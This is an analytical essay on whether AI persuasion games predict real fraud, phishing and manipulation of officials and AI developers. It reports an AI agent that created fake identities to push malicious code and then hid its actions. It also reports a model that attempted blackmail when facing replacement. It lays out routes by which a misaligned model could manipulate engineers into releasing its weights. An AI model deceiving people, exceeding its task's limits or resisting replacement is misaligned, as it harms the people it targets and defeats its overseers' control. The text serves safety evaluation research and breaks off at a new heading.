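MakeMePay starts with a target who is already talking to the con artist and ends when the target names a sum, so it imitates little beyond the request for money. MakeMeSay imitates another version of that stage, in which the target gives something away without noticing, as a receptionist might reveal which manager is on holiday. Rapport tasks deal with trust. In the one that Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, people chatted with a model and then answered questions about how they felt towards it. None of these games requires the model to get a reply from a stranger, pass a bank's checks or hide the money.

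### Which stages gangs give to machines

Crime syndicates in Southeast Asia run romance-baiting scams from guarded compounds, where they force thousands of trafficked people to write the messages. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, mostly trafficking survivors but also team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff handled the first three stages of the scam, working from scripts. Once a victim trusted the scammer, a senior colleague took over and got the money. Insiders said the gangs kept this stage for their most skilled people because a mistake could waste weeks of work.

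The researchers began asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. Nobody described a gang that had fully automated the trust-building stage, let alone a whole scam.

MakeMePay therefore simulates the stage that these gangs are least willing to hand over to a machine. Even if a model became much better at asking for money, a compound might still leave that to its senior staff, but it could replace most of its workforce with a model that could keep up a hundred friendships for a month without mixing them up. Rapport tasks are closer to that work, but they test whether someone likes a model after one chat, which takes much less trust than handing over savings.

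### A week of friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues tested the trust-building stage on people. For seven days, 22 participants each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners. The participants believed that both partners were human and that the study was about how people form relationships online. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an agent (a language model with software that lets it act by itself over time) that ran mainly on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

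The agent got 46% of participants (about ten people) to install its app, while the human partners got 18% (about four). Participants also trusted the agent more, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.007). They sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive".

The evidence for the gap in installations is weaker than the evidence for the gap in trust. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, with different stories, so some of the difference may be due to the apps. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out. The human partners were also amateurs, without a real scammer's months of practice. Installing a free app costs nothing, so Gressel and colleagues warn against reading the 46% as a forecast of financial loss.

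It is still the closest thing to a real test of this stage, and a game score would have done little to predict the result. A con artist who spent all ten rounds of MakeMePay listening well and never mentioned money would probably score close to zero. The agent also relied on software that gave it a memory from one day to the next and made the timing of its replies look human, while a game score measures the model without that software.

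Refusals in games may be misleading here as well. MakeMePay casts the model as a con artist, which gives it an obvious reason to decline. A criminal who wants a model to befriend someone need not mention a crime. Gressel and colleagues ran three automatic content filters on 250 invented romance-baiting conversations, each covering a week of friendly messages before any request for money. Llama Guard 3, a filter made by Meta, flagged 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, but no filter correctly identified a single romance-baiting conversation. (OpenAI's filter did flag 18.8% of them, all for innocent remarks.)

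### How many people click

Researchers can't steal from their participants, so most phishing experiments measure only whether people click. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, sent emails to 101 volunteers from universities. Ordinary phishing emails got 12% of recipients to click, compared with 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails from a fully automated system, and 56% for emails from the same system with human corrections.

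These figures became the standard evidence that AI had caught up with human experts at phishing. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same percentages for the same 101 people, so it is a journal version of the earlier paper, not a replication.

Each group had only about 25 people, so the true click rates for experts and AI could differ by nearly 30 percentage points in either direction. The comparison also favoured the AI, because it wrote a separate email for each person while the experts wrote one email for their whole group. And the volunteers were unusually easy to reach, because they had told the researchers where they studied or worked and in what field, and they were expecting marketing emails.

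In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) avoided most of these problems. They ran their experiment as part of a university's security training, with about 7,700 recipients, and their system started with only each person's email address. Generic phishing emails got 3.9% of recipients to click, whether a person or a model had written them. Emails personalised by a model got 10.0% to click, and emails personalised by hand got 24.2%.

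People who wrote to each recipient individually did more than twice as well as the models. This comparison may underrate the models, because Czybik and colleagues used only open models that an attacker could run in private and did not tune them. They regard 10.0% as a lower bound. Someone with a leading commercial model might do better, though we can't tell from this experiment how much better.

An earlier experiment on a similar scale found no such gap. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested emails on about 9,000 staff at another university, and the model's emails did about as well as those written by communications professionals. The emails were general templates, like the generic ones in Czybik and colleagues' experiment, where it also made no difference whether a person or a model wrote them. Lateral phishing emails come from a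 colleague's hijacked account, so much of the recipient's trust exists before the email is written.

Older people lose large sums to fraud. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) tested model-written phishing emails on 108 senior volunteers. Each received up to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful. The study had no human-written emails for comparison, so the 11% is evidence that the threat exists but doesn't show how much AI adds to it.

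Other studies measure people's stated choices or their ratings of messages instead of actual clicks. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), people read model-written phishing messages and chose what they would do. They chose to open the link in 36.9% of 1,436 responses. That is nearly four times the rate at which real recipients clicked on Czybik and colleagues' personalised emails, although the messages and the people were different. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated emails on qualities including how suspicious they seemed and how well made they were. The researchers did not measure whether the emails worked, because testing them on their targets raises ethical concerns.

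Across these experiments, the click rate for model-written emails runs from about 4% to 56%. Much of that range must come from who the recipients were, what they expected and what the email offered. A game score can't reflect these factors, because each game has one setting. It could still be useful if it ranked models in the same order as their success at fraud, but checking that would require results for the same models in both the games and the fraud experiments. Heiding and Lermen break down their clicks by model, but 12 clicks are far too few to rank five models: 8 of 91 emails for Meta's, 3 of 83 for xAI's, 1 of 22 for Anthropic's, 0 of 40 for DeepSeek's and 0 of 33 for OpenAI's.

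### From the click to the money

In their analysis of the economics, Heiding and colleagues calculate what a phisher can expect to earn from one target, before costs:

expected revenue = (chance of a click) × (chance that a click leads to money) × (amount obtained).

Their experiment measured only the first of these, since a click led to a survey. MakeMePay goes further by recording how many targets pay and how much. But its targets are simulated and their money is imaginary, so its scores can't show what a real customer would do when a phishing page asks for her bank password.

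An experiment with phone calls is closer to MakeMeSay. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), volunteers played a company secretary who held both public and sensitive information, and an AI system called them to try to get the sensitive information. They didn't know that the callers were automated. The researchers ran the calls in four waves to test whether people who knew more about the study guarded the information better. No developer reports varying the target's wariness in this way in MakeMeSay, even though companies train their staff to be more wary. The volunteers had less to lose than a real secretary would, because their employer was fictional.

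Safeguards can stop a fraud after the victim has been persuaded. A retired doctor of 85 who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's experiment had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the payment. In a persuasion game, that scam would still count as a win for the fraudster.

Other checks act before the target sees anything. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, automatic defences detected 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days, while 934 others, about 5% of the total, got through and led to successful attacks. A small change in that share could matter more than a large change in persuasiveness. If the defences had missed 10%, successful attacks might have doubled with no improvement in the writing.

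Language models may also strengthen the filters. Heiding and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and none of 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a filter that wrongly flags 15% of genuine mail could also flag none of them by luck. Bethany and colleagues' university delivered about 30 million emails in 90 days, so wrongly flagging even 1% would have affected about 300,000 emails.

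### What official losses reveal about AI

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite. There were more than 147,000 victims, so the average loss was about $33,000. The true total is probably higher, because many victims don't report fraud.

That total doesn't show AI's share, because it combines frauds that involved a language model with frauds that did not. Trends in reported fraud don't show it either, because they began well before criminals had good language models. Complaints to the FBI about phishing rose from around 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. The US Federal Trade Commission's count of high-loss impersonation scams against older people more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024.

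Even with better records, officials would still have to define which losses to attribute to AI. Every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI was using ChatGPT, so a count of all AI-assisted fraud might include nearly every dollar their gangs stole. The gangs would have stolen much of that money without AI. Uplift is the additional amount they stole because of AI, and estimating it requires a comparison with gangs that lack the technology, or with the same gangs before they adopted it.

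The losses are also hard to compare with the thresholds in safety frameworks. If AI increased older Americans' reported losses by a fifth, the added damage would be about $1 billion a year, spread over tens of thousands of separate frauds. OpenAI's governance framework sets its threshold at the same amount, but for a single incident.

### Skill, cheapness or languages?

A model could help gangs do more than they already can if it is more skilled than the people it replaces, costs less, or speaks languages they don't.

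How much a model helps a phishing gang depends on how the gang writes its emails now. Czybik and colleagues' results imply that a gang sending everyone the same email would get nearly three times as many clicks if it used the models they tested to personalise the emails. A gang that already writes to each target by hand would lose more than half its clicks per email by switching to those models, and would get more clicks in total only if it sent many more emails. It easily could, since researching and writing one email by hand took Heiding and colleagues about 34 minutes. A game that compares models with one another in a single conversation measures neither the gain from personalising emails nor the gain from sending more of them.

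Insiders from the compounds told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to further automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model's output. That could change quickly if models become cheaper or if police raids make it harder to hold workers captive. Gangs without captive workers already have a stronger reason to automate.

Models may currently help the gangs most with languages. The gangs routinely use ChatGPT to write to victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian, languages in which many of their workers could not otherwise hold a convincing conversation. This lets a gang target whole countries where it could otherwise defraud almost no one. A MakeMePay score from games in English would not measure this benefit. But the interviews establish only that gangs use models this way, and nobody has measured how much extra money it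 brings in.

### An agent that turned to deception unasked

In all of these frauds, a criminal gives the orders. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed a case in which nobody had asked for deception. Its staff had set AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, some agents went onto the live internet and acted against real people and organisations.

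In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* describes how one fake account claimed to have checked the code and found it harmless, and another thanked it for its independent review. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look innocent and considered coming back under a new name. The episode lasted 34.5 hours. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

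AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public instructions and accounts that later agents found and used.

The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and it hadn't told the agents to avoid social engineering. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the agent believe it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, although other agents went outside the rules even when they had everything they needed for the intended solution. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it thought the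 situation was fictional. The incident shows that such behaviour is possible, but we can't reliably estimate from it how often the behaviour would happen elsewhere.

A high win rate in MakeMeSay could have suggested that Mythos 5 was able to pursue a hidden aim in conversation, but not that it would choose to do so, unasked, to solve a technical problem. The game also doesn't give a player a day and a half, a choice of targets, or invented colleagues to vouch for it. MakeMeSay tests only one stage of a social engineering attack, and the agent attempted nearly all of them, including the cover-up.

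A high score would also have been a poor guide to how the attack ended. The maintainer could examine the code instead of deciding which account sounded more trustworthy. Another member of the public, suspicious of the agent's code, opened it in an isolated environment built for that purpose. MakeMeSay and MakeMePay give their targets nothing comparable to inspect, so their scores can't show whether a persuader that fools careless people could also fool somebody who checks. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

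## Do the scores bear on the manipulation of decision-makers and AI developers?

A fraud gang can fail with 99 people out of 100 and still profit. But a supplier that secretly instructs its AI assistant to favour one policy gains nothing unless the minister who relies on the assistant approves that policy. A misaligned model that needs an engineer to skip a safety check is in a similar position, because only a few engineers have the authority to skip it.

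### When one person has to yield

A game score is an average over many games, so it can hide big differences between targets. If a model wins 30% of its games against people, each person might yield three times in ten, or three people in ten might always yield and the rest never. The difference wouldn't matter to a propagandist with a million targets, but it would to a supplier who needs one minister's approval. In the second case the minister is either sure to approve or sure to refuse, and the supplier can't tell which from the 30%. A MakeMeSay score is even less informative about this if the same language model plays the target in every game, because it averages over codewords and luck but not over people.

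A minister also has staff, procedures and time. Officials can check the assistant's figures, and lawyers can object before anything takes effect. In its simplest form,

chance of harm = (chance that the minister is persuaded) × (chance that the decision survives the checks).

Suppose Model A frightens and hurries ministers into agreeing 60% of the time, but officials overturn 95% of those decisions when they review them calmly. Model B presents only the true facts that favor one side. It persuades 30% of ministers, and officials miss the slant in 40% of those cases. With these invented numbers, Model A causes harm 3% of the time and Model B 12%, but a game that ended when the target agreed would rank Model A first.

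The checks may also be weaker than they look, because if the minister's advisers question the same assistant themselves, they may get the same slanted answers and mistake them for confirmation.

### Advisers with a hidden goal

Researchers have tested secretly biased AI advisers on ordinary people. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 233 adults through the Chinese social media app WeChat and the research recruitment site Prolific. Each participant read about an imaginary person's problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or making up with a close friend, and rated four choices. One choice suited the person best, and the others were harmful in some way, like a product that probably didn't exist or one with a costly subscription. The participant then talked to an adviser built on GPT-4o for at least ten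 turns and rated the choices again.

The neutral adviser had instructions to help. The manipulative adviser secretly aimed to steer the participant towards one harmful choice. Under its instructions, it earned 100 points for that choice, 50 for another harmful one and none for the best one. A third adviser had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics. All three could see the participant's personality scores.

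In the shopping scenarios, participants switched to a harmful choice 61.4% of the time after talking to the manipulative adviser, compared with 28.3% after talking to the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, a gap of about 26 points rather than 33.) In the emotional scenarios, the rates were 42.3% and 12.8%. Some participants switched from one harmful choice to another, so the rates don't measure how often the adviser achieved its exact aim.

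The list of tactics barely raised the rate of harmful switches. It may even have made the adviser's manipulation easier to notice, since 28.9% of shoppers who talked to the third adviser mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% for the simpler manipulative adviser. But with about 40 people in each group, that is a difference of only about six people.

The participants had little reason to resist. They were choosing for somebody else, among imaginary products, and lost nothing if they chose badly.

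Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to an official's work in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to play a city mayor with money left to divide among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. The participants proposed a division, got feedback from a model, discussed it and made a final decision. The model was GPT-3.5, which the researchers had secretly set up to be liberal, conservative or neutral.

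Democrats who talked to the conservative model and Republicans who talked to the liberal model each moved about 8.4% of the money, on average, towards the other party's usual priorities. The Democrats cut education by 5.7 percentage points and welfare by 2.7, and gave 5.5 points more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. The Republicans gave 5.0 points more to education and 3.4 more to welfare, and cut public safety by 6.6 and veterans by 1.8. Only half of these eight changes differed significantly from those of people who had talked to the neutral model.

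An average shift is informative when a mayor or minister is deciding on an amount, because a partial shift is enough to do harm. If the decision is yes or no, a shift matters only if it changes the decision.

About 54% of the people who talked to a biased model recognised the bias, and they were swayed about as much as those who didn't. Fisher and colleagues caution that they may have had too few participants to detect a difference. Participants judged the bias only after the conversation, so the comparison doesn't show whether a warning beforehand would have helped.

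The biased and neutral models used much the same persuasion techniques but differed in emphasis. The conservative model emphasised citizens' safety, while the liberal one emphasised fairness. A count of manipulative techniques, like the one Akbulut and colleagues use to measure propensity, might therefore not distinguish a biased adviser from a neutral one.

Even honest advice changes decisions, which is why both experiments needed a neutral adviser for comparison. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested AI advice on 1,500 people in 30 kinds of decision. On average, the advice moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most surveyed experts had predicted. Flattering advice moved them away less. A minister who changes her mind after consulting an assistant may simply have learned something. Attitude reversal, however, counts any movement towards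 the persuader's side as a success, regardless of how far a neutral adviser would have moved people.

Neither experiment suggests that the model had to be an outstanding persuader. GPT-3.5 was already old when Fisher and colleagues used it, and GPT-4o did as well without the tactics as with them. The advisers did have a hidden aim and a person who had come to them for help. MakeMeSay includes the hidden aim, but its target has no decision to make and no reason to want advice. Sabour and colleagues similarly argue that games in general reduce human behaviour to predictable patterns and may leave out the biases and emotions behind real decisions.

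### Would officials and executives be as easy to sway?

People who answer surveys online differ from ministers in their experience, what they have at stake and the help they can call on. Doctors are a useful intermediate case because they are responsible professionals and researchers can check whether their decisions are right.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

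A dishonest supplier could likewise give months of sound advice before misleading someone on the one decision that mattered, but no persuasion game lets a model build a record of being right.

Other specialists were harder to influence. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their own first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. Only about 7% of cases were clear examples of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends and discount evidence against it. A minister who has already made up her mind might be equally reluctant, although many participants in the experiments by Sabour and Fisher, who also recorded a first choice before talking to the model, changed it afterward.

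In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6% when they could use a language model. But they resisted only 35% of wrong advice that had a supporting citation, compared with 92% of wrong advice that lacked one. A deceptive AI adviser to a minister could supply citations for all its claims.

Explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

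Ministers decide on epidemics, tax and defence without being specialists in any of them, so on a technical question a minister may be closer to a member of the public than to a specialist such as an experienced radiologist. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to verify. Accountability could make ministers more careful, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias appears to vary with accountability, the task and the interface. The same report describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, and the same may be true of ministers, who have little time.

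Higher stakes may also weaken the effect of advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with another person. Neither kind of advice changed how much people chose to give. The researchers had promised that there was no deception, so the study didn't test an adviser with a secret aim. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that real purchases would show the large shifts that Sabour and colleagues found in imaginary ones.

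Colleagues seem to offer some protection against manipulation. In *Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) had nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Those who consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse, while those who talked to their peers became more cautious and their forecasts improved. One share price is a narrow test, and optimistic forecasts that are wrong in one period can be right in the next. But if peers improve decisions, a minister whose staff think for themselves is better protected than one person in an online experiment.

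Questioning the assistant itself may not be a reliable way to check its advice. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 defended it with more statistics. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but didn't change its conclusion. As they asked more questions, it used a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its logic and its rapport with the user.

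Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants gave in. Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the model dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer, in which case it was reasonable for GPT-4 to defend its answer. Relying on GPT-4 could still make people's work worse. BCG reports that in its own experiment, people who used GPT-4 for a business problem beyond its abilities did 23% worse than people who worked without it.

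The effect seen in online participants probably also occurs in officials and executives, because experienced doctors and managers were also misled, but its size probably differs. The threat model describes a working official who has a secretly biased adviser and whose staff then review the decision, and none of these experiments tested that situation. Until one does, a figure like 61.4% is better read as evidence that people can be steered than as the chance that a given minister will be steered.

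### How a model might manipulate its developers

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to the companies that build AI. It considers how a misaligned model that a company uses internally, for instance to help with research, might try to sway employees towards decisions that serve the model's own goal and harm the company.

They divide manipulation into three types, each with two forms:

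- **Incentivisation** changes what is in the employee's interest, through a reward (inducement) or a threat (coercion).
- **Persuasion** changes the employee's beliefs or values, through reasons that are at least superficially valid (rational) or by exploiting biases (non-rational).
- **Deception** creates a false belief, through false claims (explicit) or by leaving out contrary evidence (implicit).

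This definition is much broader than Akbulut and colleagues' definition, which leaves out coercion and rational persuasion. The existing games cover only part of the broader definition. The table compares the games with four routes that Dassanayake and colleagues describe.

| Route | What the model does | Closest game | What the game leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Threatens to reveal a compromising fact about an employee | None | A secret and a reputation to lose |
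| Bribery | Promises an ambitious employee a large future reward | None | A reward that the target wants and expects to receive |
| Appeal to conscience | Convinces an employee that the model deserves more freedom | Attitude reversal | Acting on the new belief at the risk of a career |
| Slow cultural change | Earns a team's trust and gradually makes caution seem like an obstacle | None | A shared history and colleagues who influence one another |

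Blackmail requires hardly any conversational skill. If the secret is damaging enough, one blunt sentence will do, so a model that loses every game of MakeMeSay could still be an effective blackmailer.

Bribery depends on whether the employee believes the model can deliver what it offers. MakeMePay involves money, but there the target gives it to the model. Dassanayake and colleagues expect only a small fraction of employees to be open to a bribe, but one is enough if that person has the necessary access. An average over all employees would therefore make the danger look negligible.

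Slow cultural change is the form of manipulation least like a game, because a game needs a moment at which the target loses, and slow change may not have one. Each conversation may look like ordinary help, and each request may be reasonable by itself. The harm is in what a team comes to accept after months of such conversations.

### Would a misaligned model try?

The first of three claims that Dassanayake and colleagues make about this threat is that a misaligned model would probably attempt manipulation. They argue that people are often the weakest point in a company's security, and that a model many employees use has many chances to influence them. They also cite evidence that current models deceive and manipulate. In one experiment, models trained to get good ratings from users learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with the rest. In Anthropic's safety tests, Claude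 Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement.

The 84% is striking, but it is the rate in a situation that the testers created. To estimate how often a model would attempt blackmail in ordinary use, we would also have to know how often such a situation arises:

chance of an attempt = (chance that the situation arises) × (chance of blackmail when it does).

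If the situation arose in one conversation in 10,000, there would be about one attempt per 12,000 conversations. That would be rare for any one employee, but a company whose staff had a million conversations with the model could expect about 84 attempts. These estimates depend entirely on how often the situation arises, which nobody has measured.

The second term may not carry over to real use either. A model might play the villain in an obviously staged scenario because it treats the scenario as fiction and the plot seems to call for one, or it might behave better than usual because it recognises a test. Dassanayake and colleagues raise the second possibility in discussing "honeypots", simulated workplaces that give a model an opportunity and a motive to misbehave. They conclude that good behaviour in a honeypot is weak evidence that a model is trustworthy, yet they rely on bad behaviour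 in a staged scenario as evidence of what models will do.

That argument is partly defensible, because one blackmail attempt shows that a model is capable of making one, and a hundred refusals don't rule out a later attempt. But it supports only the conclusion that models sometimes choose manipulation, not 84% or any other figure as a rate for real offices.

The AISI agents that invented people to pressure a software maintainer are better evidence in one respect, because nobody had written a script that encouraged this. But they were pursuing the task AISI had set, so the incident is evidence that a model may choose deceptive means for an assigned task, not that it had a goal of its own.

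Much of the first claim also follows from the definition of misalignment. If employees could stop a model from reaching a goal that its developers never intended, influencing them is an obvious thing for the model to try. The claim assumes that such a model exists, but how likely a company is to build one is a harder question. Game scores don't help answer that question or show whether the model would try to influence employees, because models in these games are told to manipulate.

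### Would it succeed?

The second claim is that manipulation would probably succeed within a few years unless companies prepared for it. Dassanayake and colleagues accept that 2025 models probably couldn't sustain a campaign against real employees, but they base the claim on the abilities those models already had and expect rapid improvement. They cite experiments in which GPT-4 outperformed people in 64% of structured debates and GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, an effect that lasted two months. They also cite tasks from Phuong and colleagues, which include building rapport and defending a falsehood.

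These results come from games and conversations with volunteers. Applying them to decision-makers and AI developers assumes that they carry over, which still has to be shown. A volunteer risks little by agreeing that a conspiracy theory is less likely than they thought, whereas an engineer who gives a model access it shouldn't have could lose her job.

AI engineers also know a good deal about language models. A short tutorial made people harder to persuade in Fan and colleagues' trials. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, the bias had somewhat less effect on participants who said they knew more about AI than most people, but this was only a correlation and appeared on only a few measures. Most measures showed no clear difference.

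On the other hand, engineers rely on models for work that is slow and difficult to check, and people seem to defer most on such work. Dassanayake and colleagues add that competition between AI companies creates pressure to take risks, and a model could exploit that pressure by presenting a safety check as a delay that would put the company behind its competitors. A model could also misreport the results of an experiment, as OpenAI has warned. It would then not need to persuade anyone of anything controversial, because the engineer would make a sensible decision based on false information.

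The premise about ability has gained support since 2025, as models have out-argued expert debaters. The idea that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly has less support, at least for political persuasion, where Hackenburg and colleagues found bigger models only slightly more persuasive. Neither result comes from an AI company's own staff.

The first two claims also have to be true of the same model. The evidence that models attempt manipulation comes from systems that, according to the paper, were probably too weak to succeed at it in real companies. The prediction that manipulation will succeed is about later systems, whose developers will have had time to train them either to avoid it or to hide it.

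### Could success lead to catastrophe?

The third claim is about what this manipulation could lead to. A manipulated employee could help copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that anyone can use to run it. Copies outside the company could then operate without supervision, acquire money and computers, and perhaps help carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Alternatively, the company's culture could deteriorate until nobody insisted on the precautions that would have prevented this.

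Each step towards catastrophe needs its own evidence. An engineer who has been persuaded to help may not have access to the weights or may need a colleague's approval. Running a copy of the model does not by itself produce a weapon. Dassanayake and colleagues claim only that catastrophe is possible, and the number of steps involved is a reason to think it unlikely in any given case.

Unlikely may not be good enough. Suppose a model has a 10% chance in a given year of attempting to manipulate an employee into releasing its weights, the attempt has a 10% chance of persuading the employee, and a persuaded employee has a 10% chance of getting the weights out. Then

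0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one chance in a thousand. As an example of a limit that a company might set, Dassanayake and colleagues give one chance in a million per year that a model will release its own weights. The invented figure is a thousand times higher. Sceptics can reasonably dispute every number in the chain, but they would have to lower them a great deal to reach that limit.

### Does failing a game make a model safe to use internally?

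A company that wants to use a model internally can prepare a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable. In one version, the *inability argument*, the company argues that the model can't manipulate employees successfully even if it tries, because it fails when evaluators test it.

For this kind of evidence, Dassanayake and colleagues ask for much more than a low game score. They say the tests should resemble the workplace, cover a wide range of settings and human targets, and bring out the model's full ability. As an example threshold, they suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on every task.

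To meet that threshold, evaluators would have to run each task about 4,600 times without a single success. If a model's true success rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 1% only when *n* reaches about 4,600. OpenAI's 1,600 games of MakeMeSay per model would be too few, because a model that lost all of them could still have a true win rate of nearly 0.3% at the 99% confidence level.

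Dassanayake and colleagues also argue that manipulation tests need human participants to be realistic, so 4,600 attempts at each task would require 4,600 conversations with people. Grok 4.20's 8% win rate is 80 times the suggested limit. Even that limit would offer little protection against a model that could make thousands of attempts.

A model that fails at MakeMeSay might still be able to manipulate an engineer, because the game is harder in some ways, even if easier in others. In the game, the model may not say the codeword, must finish within 30 turns and has no relationship with the target to draw on. A model at work has none of these restrictions, so it can ask openly for what it wants, give a plausible reason and rely on trust built over months of useful service.

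High scores are also inconclusive. A model that wins 72% of its MakeMeSay games has failed to demonstrate inability at the game, but that doesn't mean it could get an engineer to skip a safety check. If a company included MakeMeSay in its test suite, almost any leading model would breach the 0.1% limit, and the company would learn little about whether its own staff could be manipulated.

Evidence is missing on whether a model would succeed at the harmful act. Dassanayake and colleagues wrote in 2025 that scenarios in which a model manipulates people to pursue a misaligned goal "have not yet been tested". Anthropic's blackmail scenario tested whether the model would attempt blackmail, but the engineer was fictional, so it couldn't show whether a real one would have given in. MakeMeSay measures whether manipulation succeeds, but the target is a model and the purpose is trivial. Combining the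 two results wouldn't fill the gap, because neither test includes a real employee with something to lose.

Companies can also argue indirectly that a model is unable to manipulate people, by showing that it lacks an ability that manipulation requires. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest three such abilities: awareness of its own situation, long-term planning, and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. They regard theory of mind as essential because a manipulator must predict how the target will react.

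Experiments with o3 by Moore, Cooper and colleagues cast doubt on this. The model usually failed to persuade a scripted bot whose wishes it had to work out, but it did at least as well as human persuaders with people, who tended to volunteer what they wanted. An employee who asks an assistant for help also tells it what she wants, often in great detail. Dassanayake and colleagues themselves consider indirect arguments generally weaker than direct tests, because a company can't be sure it has thought of every way a model might manipulate someone.

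## What do games miss about the choice of target and personalisation?

A fraudster or a campaign has to decide whom to contact and what to say, whereas an employee who asks an AI assistant for help has started the conversation herself. *Targeting* is choosing whom to approach, as when a gang buys a list of recently widowed people and calls only them. *Personalisation* is adapting what is said to the person approached, as when the caller mentions the dead spouse's name. The gang could target without personalising by reading the same script to everyone on the list, or personalise without targeting by writing to everyone in a town and mentioning the street each person lives on.

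The word "microtargeting" often covers both targeting and personalisation. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, people who read real political advertisements from Facebook found them more persuasive when the text suited how open they were to new experiences. A party could exploit this by sending each advertisement only to the people it suits, which is targeting, or by rewriting one advertisement for each reader, which is personalisation.

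Persuasion games usually involve neither choosing a target nor personalising the approach. In the version of MakeMeSay that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran, one fixed model plays the target in all 50 games and only the codeword changes. In the UK Government's version, the same model plays the manipulator, the target and the judge by default. Success at persuading a copy of itself is weak evidence that a model can adapt to a stranger.

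MakeMePay has different kinds of target, but the evaluator picks them. According to the UK Government's *Make Me Pay* page, a guarded target expects the other player to deceive it and is instructed not to give money away for any reason, while a generous one wants to give its money away as soon as possible. A con artist who could choose would talk only to the generous target. The model playing the con artist also knows very little about the target. The instructions that Fan and colleagues adapted from the original game describe the target as an individual who has $100 and whom the model will not meet again.

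### Choosing whom to approach

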